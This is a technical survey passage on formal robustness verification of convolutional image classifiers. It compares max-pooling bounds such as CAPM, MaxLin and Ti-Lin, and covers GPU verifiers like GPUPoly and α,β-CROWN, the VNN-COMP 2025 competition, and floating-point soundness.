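### A maximum as a chain of ReLUs

A maximum over several inputs can also be written with ReLUs, by comparing one new input at a time with the largest value so far:

- y₁ = x₁
- y₂ = y₁ + ReLU(x₂ − y₁)
- y₃ = y₂ + ReLU(x₃ − y₂)
- y₄ = y₃ + ReLU(x₄ − y₃)

The last value is the maximum of a 2-by-2 window. Once max-pooling is rewritten with ReLUs in this way, any method that can bound a ReLU can bound it, but the network becomes deeper. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) describes a verifier that combines linear programming with a search over the possible states of the ReLU and max-pooling nodes. The verifier handles the pooling nodes directly because rewriting them would take many more ReLUs.

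Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) adopted the rewriting in *CAPM* and found a way to limit the computation it needs. Each ReLU in the chain needs a range for its input, x_{j+1} − y_j. Running a separate backward pass for each one would be very slow, so CAPM computes the range from the limits it already has. The running maximum y_j lies between the largest lower limit and the largest upper limit of the inputs so far, and subtracting this range from that of x_{j+1} gives a range for the difference. CAPM then relaxes every ReLU as Wong and Kolter did and bounds the margin through their dual network. The running time is O(W²NK), where W is the largest layer width, N the number of neurons and K the size of the pooling window, compared with O(W²N) for Wong and Kolter's method without pooling.

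The planes that result from this chain are not especially tight. With two inputs, the upper one is the same as CNN-Cert's. With four inputs that all range over [0, 1], it is

0.125x₁ + 0.125x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 0.875,

which reaches 1.875, compared with 1.75 for CNN-Cert and 1 for MaxLin. The weights also depend on the order in which the chain takes the inputs, although the order makes no difference to the maximum.

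Bai and colleagues compared CAPM with DeepPoly and PRIMA, a slower and more precise method described below. They added max-pooling layers to three standard test networks and used the first 100 test images. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified MNIST images that each method certified for an l_∞ perturbation of size ε, and the average time per image. "Fast" and "PGD" are two kinds of training on adversarial examples.

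| Network and training | ε | CAPM | DeepPoly | PRIMA | CAPM time (s) | DeepPoly time (s) | PRIMA time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, normal | 0.03 | 65% | 40% | 79% | 1.1 | 9.5 | 230 |
| Small, Fast | 0.03 | 85% | 72% | 92% | 1.2 | 9.0 | 71 |
| Small, PGD | 0.03 | 97% | 91% | 97% | 1.2 | 6.8 | 25 |
| Small, PGD | 0.04 | 84% | 53% | 85% | 2.0 | 8.2 | 150 |
| Medium, normal | 0.01 | 93% | 95% | 96% | 4.7 | 11 | 15 |
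| Medium, Fast | 0.03 | 88% | 88% | 96% | 4.2 | 10 | 35 |
| Medium, PGD | 0.03 | 96% | 96% | 97% | 4.7 | 9.2 | 27 |
| Medium, PGD | 0.04 | 89% | 87% | 93% | 4.6 | 11 | 59 |
| Big, normal | 0.01 | 73% | 86% | 86% | 338 | 1,493 | 5,560 |

PRIMA certified at least as many images as CAPM in every row, but CAPM was between 3 and 200 times as fast. CAPM certified many more images than DeepPoly on the small network, about as many on the medium one and fewer on the big one.

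On CIFAR-10, CAPM certified 87.5% of the images for the small network at ε = 0.0024, compared with 26% for PRIMA and 25% for DeepPoly. For the big network at ε = 0.0006, DeepPoly needed three days for 100 images and PRIMA needed six and a half days. CAPM was 20 times as fast as DeepPoly and 40 times as fast as PRIMA, which works out to about four hours. Both values of ε are smaller than the step between adjacent pixel values in an 8-bit image, if pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1.

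The chain's planes do not explain such a large lead, and Bai and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. They compared complete programs, which can also differ in their intermediate bounds, ReLU relaxations and handling of the input scale. MaxLin's tests inside CNN-Cert are better evidence about pooling bounds, because only those bounds changed. CAPM is also less general, since it requires convolution, ReLU and pooling in a fixed order and has no skip connections.

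### Can auto_LiRPA handle max-pooling?

The auto_LiRPA library implements Xu, Shi and colleagues' backward substitution on general networks, and the verifier α,β-CROWN is built on it. Bai and colleagues also say in the CAPM paper that the library provides functions for max-pooling but is "currently unable to function properly on maxpool-based CNNs".

Their own experiments show that this is too broad. They ran α,β-CROWN on three max-pooled MNIST networks they had designed to fit its restrictions, and it certified up to 37% of the images. CAPM certified between 66% and 97% in the same settings. But this comparison leaves out branch and bound, α,β-CROWN's main strength. When its first bounds are not good enough, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases where a chosen ReLU is on or off and bounds each case separately. Bai and colleagues counted every image that would have needed splitting as uncertified,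 because splitting took more than 13 GB of GPU memory or more than five minutes per image.

In the 2025 Ti-Lin experiments, α,β-CROWN was allowed to split and had up to an hour per image. Using its own pooling bounds, which it adjusts during the computation, it certified 79.8% of the images on a four-layer max-pooled MNIST network and 63.6% on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, so the library does work on max-pooled networks. The complaint about running time is fairer, because the verifier ran out of time on more than 90% of the images on the MNIST networks with five to eight layers.

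### Constraints on several neurons at once

All the planes so far bound one pooling output at a time. *PRIMA* (2021) instead bounds small groups of neurons together. A simple case with two ReLUs shows what this can gain. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Both ReLUs have the input range [−2, 2]. Adding their separate upper lines gives a + b ≤ x₁ + 2, which allows the sum to reach 3. The true sum never exceeds 2, because raising x₂ increases one ReLU's input and lowers the other's. The joint constraint a + b ≤ 2 enforces this limit, which no combination of separate constraints on a and b can do.

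The tightest joint constraints describe the convex hull of the values that a group's inputs and outputs can take together. An earlier method computed this hull exactly for small groups of ReLUs, but the exact computation limited the number and size of the groups. PRIMA breaks the problem into lower-dimensional parts and computes an approximate hull, so it can handle more groups. It also covers tanh, the sigmoid and max-pooling.

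The computation remains slow, as the CAPM timings show. Using joint constraints only for the ReLUs and a good single plane for pooling can keep some of the benefit. In ERAN, Xiao and colleagues combined MaxLin's planes with joint ReLU constraints on a max-pooled CIFAR-10 network, for perturbations between 0.0007 and 0.0011. The combination certified up to 6.1 percentage points more of the images than ERAN's own pooling bounds and was up to 1.9 times as fast.

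For other networks, the choice of pooling plane seems to matter more than the joint constraints. In the 2025 Ti-Lin experiments on an eight-layer max-pooled MNIST network with perturbations of 2/255, 38.4% of the images were certified with DeepPoly's planes and 77.8% with Ti-Lin's. Adding joint ReLU constraints to Ti-Lin did not change the percentage.

WraAct, a newer method introduced in *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025), computes the hulls with less computation. It first replaces the function with a simpler one made of two linear pieces, then bounds that simpler function. WraAct handles groups of up to eight dimensions in 10 seconds, and on a benchmark of 100 samples it verified up to 20 more than PRIMA. The paper also reports verifying a sample on residual networks with 22,000 neurons within one minute. Max-pooling is one of several functions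 that WraAct covers, and these results do not show how much of the gain comes from it.

CNN-Abs, by Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, reduces computation in another way. It removes some of a convolutional network's connections so that the set of possible outputs can only grow, then passes the smaller network to an existing verifier. If the proof fails, it restores some of the connections and tries again. Because this simplifies the network around the pooling layers, it could work alongside a tighter pooling bound.

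### Ti-Lin overtakes MaxLin after splitting

*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*, the 2025 version of Ti-Lin, also compares the two planes inside α,β-CROWN. The table gives the percentage of images certified.

| Network with max-pooling | ε | α,β-CROWN's own bounds | With MaxLin | With Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 3/255 | 79.8% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
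| MNIST, 5 layers | 2/255 | 9.1% | 68.7% | 85.9% |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.001 | 7.1% | 57.1% | 85.7% |

Ti-Lin is now at least as good as MaxLin on every network. Some of the percentages come from very few images. Those for the CIFAR-10 network in the table come from only 14, so they correspond to 1, 8 and 12 certified images. The gap on the five-layer MNIST network is better evidence because it comes from 99 images.

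According to the paper, this happens because MaxLin's block-wise property depends on the chord above each ReLU. Once the verifier splits a ReLU into its on and off cases, the ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so the bound no longer uses a chord. In one example, MaxLin gave the better bound before any splitting, but Ti-Lin's bound became better as the splitting continued.

Volume can't fully explain this result either, since the two planes have equal volumes for any given ranges. Another possible reason is that Ti-Lin's plane usually depends on two inputs and MaxLin's on only one. When the ReLUs are exact, this dependence reaches the pixels without loss and can cancel against other paths, as it did in the second use of the two-input example.

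Hybrid-Lin, from the same paper, combines the two planes. It uses MaxLin's plane in windows where at least one ReLU has the chord as its upper line, and Ti-Lin's plane in windows where all the ReLUs are exact. In the paper's tests, Hybrid-Lin's bounds were consistently tighter than those from MaxLin alone.

The best current method therefore depends on the verifier that uses it. In these comparisons, MaxLin gives the largest certified radii for a single backward pass without splitting, and Ti-Lin or the hybrid is better with splitting. Splitting doesn't always help, however. On the eight-layer MNIST network, α,β-CROWN with Ti-Lin timed out on 95% of the images and certified 3.0%, while ordinary backward substitution with the same planes certified 77.8% in about 42 seconds per image. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because converting the network to a different file format for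 α,β-CROWN affected the network's robustness, but the number of timeouts suggests that most of the difference comes from the time that splitting takes.

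## Later verifiers on deeper networks

CNN-Cert runs on a CPU, and its largest test took an hour and a half per image. Later programs moved backward substitution to graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once. A GPU works best on dense, regular blocks of numbers and usually has less memory than a CPU can use. Unrolling a convolution into a dense matrix produces regular blocks but fills the memory with zeros. Sparse lists take less memory, but a GPU processes them less efficiently because they are irregular.

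Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, found a layout that avoids both problems. Their program, GPUPoly, is a GPU version of DeepPoly for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks. DeepPoly uses the chord above each ReLU and an adaptive line below it, so GPUPoly's substitution is close to that of CNN-Cert-Ada. Unlike CNN-Cert-Ada, DeepPoly computes a candidate limit after every substitution step and keeps the best one. In the one-dimensional example above, substituting down to the pixels limited z₁ = a₁ − a₂ to 2.5, but the ranges of a₁ and a₂ alone give the exact limit of 2, which DeepPoly would keep.

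### One window per neuron

GPUPoly bases its layout on dependence sets. A neuron's first dependence set contains the neurons that feed directly into it, its second contains those that feed into the first set, and so on. Not counting ReLU layers, which don't change the set, a bound on the neuron has coefficients only for neurons in its m-th dependence set after m substitution steps.

In a convolutional network, each of these sets is a square window that includes every channel. Its width starts at W = 1 and grows by the same rule as CNN-Cert's kernels:

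W_next = (W − 1) · stride + filter width,

where the stride and filter width belong to the convolution that the step passes through.

GPUPoly passes a bound through a convolution with the same folding rule as CNN-Cert. It scales a copy of the filter by each old coefficient, places neighbouring copies one stride apart in the new window, and adds them where they overlap. GPUPoly performs this operation, called a transposed convolution, separately for every neuron. In the earlier example, the kernel (1, −0.5) and the filter (1, −1) give the copies (1, −1, 0) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which add up to (1, −1.5, 0.5) as before. The printed pseudocode sets each new coefficient to zero inside the loops, which would erase part of the sum, so a working program has to set the array to zero before the loops.

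All neurons in a layer have windows of the same size, so their coefficients fit into one dense array. The GPU works on many neurons and input channels in parallel. The CPU version of DeepPoly stores a list of neuron indices and coefficients instead, which also skips the zeros but does not suit parallel hardware.

The memory saving can be large. A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 65,536 neurons. A full coefficient matrix between two such layers takes about 17 GB in 32-bit numbers, more than the 16 GB on the GPU that Müller and colleagues used. Storing only the coefficients within 3-by-3 windows takes about 0.15 GB.

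The advantage of locality shrinks with depth, as it does in CNN-Cert. After 16 convolutions with 3-wide filters and stride one, the window spans 33 positions, more than the width of a CIFAR-10 image. Locality therefore can't be the main reason for fast results on a 34-layer network.

For a residual block, GPUPoly substitutes through the two branches separately, starting from the same coefficients, and adds the results neuron by neuron where the branches meet. CNN-Cert's addition of the identity kernel is the special case in which one branch is empty. The branches can produce coefficient windows of different sizes, so GPUPoly aligns them before adding. If one branch has two 3-wide convolutions and the other has none, the empty branch's single coefficient is added to the middle of the other branch's 5-wide window.

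### Skipping neurons whose sign is settled

GPUPoly stops working on a neuron once its range lies entirely on one side of zero, because its ReLU then needs no relaxation.

It begins with interval arithmetic, which is very fast, and starts a substitution only for the neurons whose ranges still cross zero. During the substitution, it regularly recomputes the ranges and removes the rows of neurons whose ranges no longer cross zero. In the small network at the start, a₂ lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic places z₄ = a₂ + 1 between 1 and 2, and that neuron needs no substitution.

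Removing rows also keeps the array dense. The GPU numbers the remaining neurons and copies their rows into a smaller matrix. If this matrix is still too large for the GPU's memory, the program processes it in pieces.

### Hardware, algorithm and training

Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with the parallel CPU version of DeepPoly on 500 images per dataset. They report the median time to check one image at one fixed ε, whereas CNN-Cert's times cover a 15-step search for a radius. DiffAI is a training method that optimizes certified bounds.

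| Network | Training | Neurons | DeepPoly on CPU | GPUPoly | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Normal | 3,010 | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Normal | 3,010 | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | Normal | 88,000 | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | DiffAI | 48,000 | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | DiffAI | 62,000 | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
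| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | DiffAI | 230,000 | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

The speed-ups in the table are ratios of the published times. The paper's text gives a speed-up of only up to 250 for normally trained networks, which does not match its table. GPUPoly's medians are also identical to those from a separate test on 10,000 images, so the two time columns may not cover the same images. Neither problem changes the overall pattern.

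Müller and colleagues did not measure separately how much the hardware and the algorithm contributed to the speed-up. However, verification sped up about as much on the fully connected networks, which have no convolutional windows to exploit, as on ConvSuper. The windows therefore seem to save little arithmetic compared with sparse lists on a CPU. Their main benefit is that they let large convolutional networks fit on a GPU. Müller and colleagues report that an existing GPU implementation of full CROWN ran out of memory on most of their networks.

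The additional factor of 20 or more on the DiffAI networks probably comes from GPUPoly's early stopping. Robust training leaves few neurons whose ranges cross zero, so GPUPoly can skip most of the substitutions. The effect is clearest in the CIFAR-10 residual networks, because two of the architectures were tested with both kinds of training. Each test used 1,000 images.

| Network | Training | ε | Correctly classified | Certified | Median time |
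|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNetTiny | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

Both ResNet18 rows use the same architecture and GPU, but the check is about 23,000 times as fast after DiffAI training, even though ε is 16 times as large. The best-known result, 34.5 ms for a 34-layer network with 967,000 neurons, also depends on this kind of training. That network classifies only 35.6% of the images correctly.

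The median also does not reflect some very slow cases. Müller and colleagues report that early stopping succeeds on most images for the robustly trained networks, but when it fails, the check can take orders of magnitude longer.

Replacing full substitution with much faster intermediate bounds can greatly reduce the number of images certified. CROWN-IBP, which uses interval arithmetic for the hidden layers, took 0.3 ms on ConvSuper but certified none of the 9,901 correctly classified images, while GPUPoly certified 8,885. On the DiffAI-trained MNIST network ConvBig, where interval arithmetic works better, CROWN-IBP certified 5,312 of 9,703 images and GPUPoly certified 8,809.

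### One rule per operation

CNN-Cert has a separate derivation for each kind of block, whereas the auto_LiRPA library of Xu and colleagues needs only one rule per operation, such as a convolution, an addition or a ReLU. Each rule takes the coefficients on the operation's output and returns coefficients on its inputs, plus a constant. The library reads the network from ordinary PyTorch code as a graph of operations and applies the rules backward from the output.

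For each value, the algorithm counts the operations that use it and that the algorithm has not yet processed. It moves past the value when the count reaches 0. In a residual block, the first convolution and the final addition both use the block's input, so the input's count starts at 2. For a single block, the algorithm produces the same kernel that Boopathy and colleagues derived by hand.

Xu and colleagues proved that the bound remains valid after every step as long as each rule is valid, so a new type of layer needs only its own rule. They applied the method to Transformers and to image networks such as DenseNet and ResNeXt. The method also works when the network's weights are perturbed instead of its input.

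auto_LiRPA also has a forward mode, which expresses each operation's bounds as linear functions of the input and passes them to the next operation. The library's current documentation lists both modes, interval arithmetic, and combinations of the three.

### Coefficients stored as patches

In their paper, Xu and colleagues treat every value as a flattened vector, so the coefficients form ordinary matrices. For convolutions, this causes the same memory problem as dense unrolling. In October 2020, the auto_LiRPA developers added a "memory efficient GPU implementation" of backward bounds for convolutional layers, according to the release notes. Müller and colleagues' out-of-memory results may not apply to this later version.

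The memory-saving mode stores a small patch of coefficients for each output position and channel. All patches share a stride and padding, which describe where they lie on the earlier layer. The patches are essentially CNN-Cert's set of kernels in a form that PyTorch can process on a GPU. Once a patch covers the whole grid, it saves no memory compared with a matrix row.

Patches mode has become a common choice. For example, CTRAIN, a package for training certifiable networks, uses it by default when calling the library.

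### Transposed convolutions as layers

A transposed convolution can also be a layer of the network itself, where it usually enlarges an image. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) certified networks with such layers that reconstruct images from noisy radio signals. The certificate bounds the average pixel error.

A transposed convolution is linear, so backward substitution through it is exact, but storing the result is difficult. With stride 2 and a 3-wide kernel, the layer's outputs depend alternately on two inputs and on one, and this pattern does not fit patches of one size that move by a constant step. According to Le and colleagues, α-CROWN, auto_LiRPA's method with optimized slopes, would need a new patch rule for this, which would be difficult to engineer.

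They avoided the problem by changing the network. Their replacement layer copies each value s times and then applies an ordinary convolution with kernel v. They proved that this equals a transposed convolution with stride s whose kernel is v convolved with a row of s ones. For s = 2, the layer can produce the kernel (1, 2, 1), which is (1, 1) convolved with (1, 1), but no v gives (1, 0, 1). The method therefore covers only some transposed convolutions, and its certificates apply to the retrained networks rather than the original ones.

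The replacement reduced image quality only slightly, by at most 0.35 decibels. Training again had a much larger effect on the certificate. The largest network, which has 143,400 parameters, had a certified average error above 1 at every noise level. After Le and colleagues fine-tuned it to have a smaller Lipschitz constant, the certified error fell to 0.08.

### More than one bounding pass

α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on auto_LiRPA, starts from the same backward bounds and then improves them in several ways. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce its developers' description.

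The α part adjusts the slopes of the lower ReLU lines by gradient ascent on the final bound, which addresses the weakness of the adaptive smallest-area rule in residual blocks. Let λ be the lower slope for x between −1 and 1.2. The upper bound on x − ReLU(x) is then 1.2(1 − λ), and the lower bound on x + ReLU(x) is −1 − λ. Optimization makes both bounds exact by moving λ to 1 for the first block and to 0 for the second, whereas the adaptive rule chooses 1 for both.

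According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the library starts this search from an ordinary CROWN pass by default and keeps the best result. The library optimizes only the last layer's bounds by default, while the competition entry optimizes the intermediate bounds too. Optimizing those requires many more slopes, because each intermediate neuron can have its own set. On very large models, the neurons in a layer can share one set, which saves memory but loosens the bound slightly.

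If the optimized bound still fails, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases. In the example with a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, separate lines allowed a + b to reach 3 although its true maximum is 2. Splitting gives three cases:

- **a is off:** the chord for b limits the sum to 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which is at most 2.
- **a is on and b is off:** the sum is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
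- **Both are on:** the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2.

The β part uses the condition that defines each case. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and we want an upper bound on x in the case x ≤ 0. The range alone gives 1. In this case −βx is never negative for any β ≥ 0, so x − βx is also an upper bound on x, and β = 1 gives the exact bound of 0. The program optimizes β together with the slopes.

α,β-CROWN also adds further linear constraints, called cutting planes, that remove impossible combinations of neuron states. For smaller networks it can hand the problem to an integer programming solver. A GPU can bound many cases at once, which makes the splitting practical. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial from 2026, describes one propagation as about as fast as a gradient computation. Like the earlier comparison to a forward pass, this leaves out the cost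 of the intermediate bounds.

Another extension, *SDP-CROWN* (2025), tightens bounds for the l_2 norm, where CNN-Cert's were especially loose. Ordinary bound propagation uses a separate range for each neuron, but SDP-CROWN can also use a limit on the Euclidean length of the vector of a layer's values. A ReLU equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value. In the earlier example with 100 pixels, the absolute values add up to at most 10ε in an l_2 ball of radius ε. The constant in the upper bound therefore falls from 50ε to 5ε, and the limit on the output falls from 55ε to 10ε, the exact maximum.

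### The 2025 competition

Each year, the VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on shared problems and equally priced hardware. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first overall among the seven tools ranked in 2025. NeuralSAT, which combines bound propagation with techniques from logic solvers, came second, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third.

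Several of the benchmarks are much larger than the networks in the CNN-Cert paper.

| Benchmark | Layers besides convolutions and ReLUs | Parameters | Tools that entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Residual blocks, batch normalization | 2.5 to 3.8 million | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV |
| Tiny ImageNet | Residual blocks, batch normalization | 3.6 million | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV |
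| VGG-16 on ImageNet | Max-pooling | 138 million | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, NNV, nnenum |

Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, however. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The overall rankings also combine these benchmarks with very different ones, such as aircraft collision avoidance and database indexing, so they don't show by how much the top tool led on residual image classifiers.

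The organizers scheduled the next edition for July 24–25, 2026, in Lisbon, according to Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.

### Rounding errors

The derivations so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic as x grows. In 32-bit floating point, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

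The order of operations also matters, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently. Programs compute convolutions with several algorithms, so the same network can give slightly different scores on different systems. Manino and colleagues note that these differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs neural network verifiers produce.

Rounding error matters more in CNN-Cert because bisection searches for the ε at which the guaranteed margin reaches zero. The largest ε that passes may therefore pass only narrowly, and a rounding error could turn a failed check into a passed one. Reporting a slightly smaller radius would make this unlikely, but would not prove that it cannot happen.

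GPUPoly accounts for rounding errors in both the verifier and the network. It stores every coefficient as an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. With three-digit numbers, for example, it would store the slope 2.5/3.5 as [0.714, 0.715]. It also widens every sum to allow for the different orders in which the network might add the terms. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations, and the standard matrix libraries don't support it. The GPUPoly times given above include this extra work. Among the 2025 competition tools, PyRAT also maintains floating-point soundness, according to its developers.

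Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, including activation functions, single layers and networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%. These tools are therefore not yet an alternative to bound propagation for networks of the size discussed here.

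### Convolution bounds in Lean

Even with correct rounding, a verifier can certify a different network from the one being run, for example if a file conversion changes the padding convention. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network once in Lean and using that definition to run, train and verify it. Lean rejects any program with incompatible array sizes.

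Their main theorem about computation graphs is that backpropagation computes the correct derivative for any graph in the supported fragment, provided the rule for each operation is correct. A proof for convolution bounds would instead have to show that the network's output stays within the computed limits for every input in the allowed region.

TorchLean's convolution module defines how to compute such limits, both by interval arithmetic and with linear bounds for a convolution followed by a ReLU, but it does not include a soundness theorem for these definitions. The module builds the full convolution matrix, which is simple to reason about but would be very large for the networks in the GPUPoly tests.

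TorchLean can also check certificates from outside programs against its own definition of the network, so users don't have to trust the program that found the bound. They still have to trust the GPU code for convolutions, which George and colleagues treat as an external component that Lean has not verified.

### The CNN-Cert code today

IBM archived the CNN-Cert repository on July 22, 2024, so the code is still available but read-only. The setup instructions from Boopathy and colleagues specify Python 3.6 and were tested with TensorFlow 1.10 and 1.12, both from 2018, so reproducing the original tables now requires an old software environment.

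For new experiments, auto_LiRPA offers both of CNN-Cert's ReLU choices, under the names "same-slope" and "adaptive". According to its documentation, the adaptive option uses a lower slope of 1 when the upper line's slope is greater than one. The upper line is never that steep, so the condition should presumably be greater than one half, which matches CROWN's rule except when the slope is exactly one half. With either option, networks with max-pooling will give different radii than in CNN-Cert, because auto_LiRPA has its own pooling bounds.
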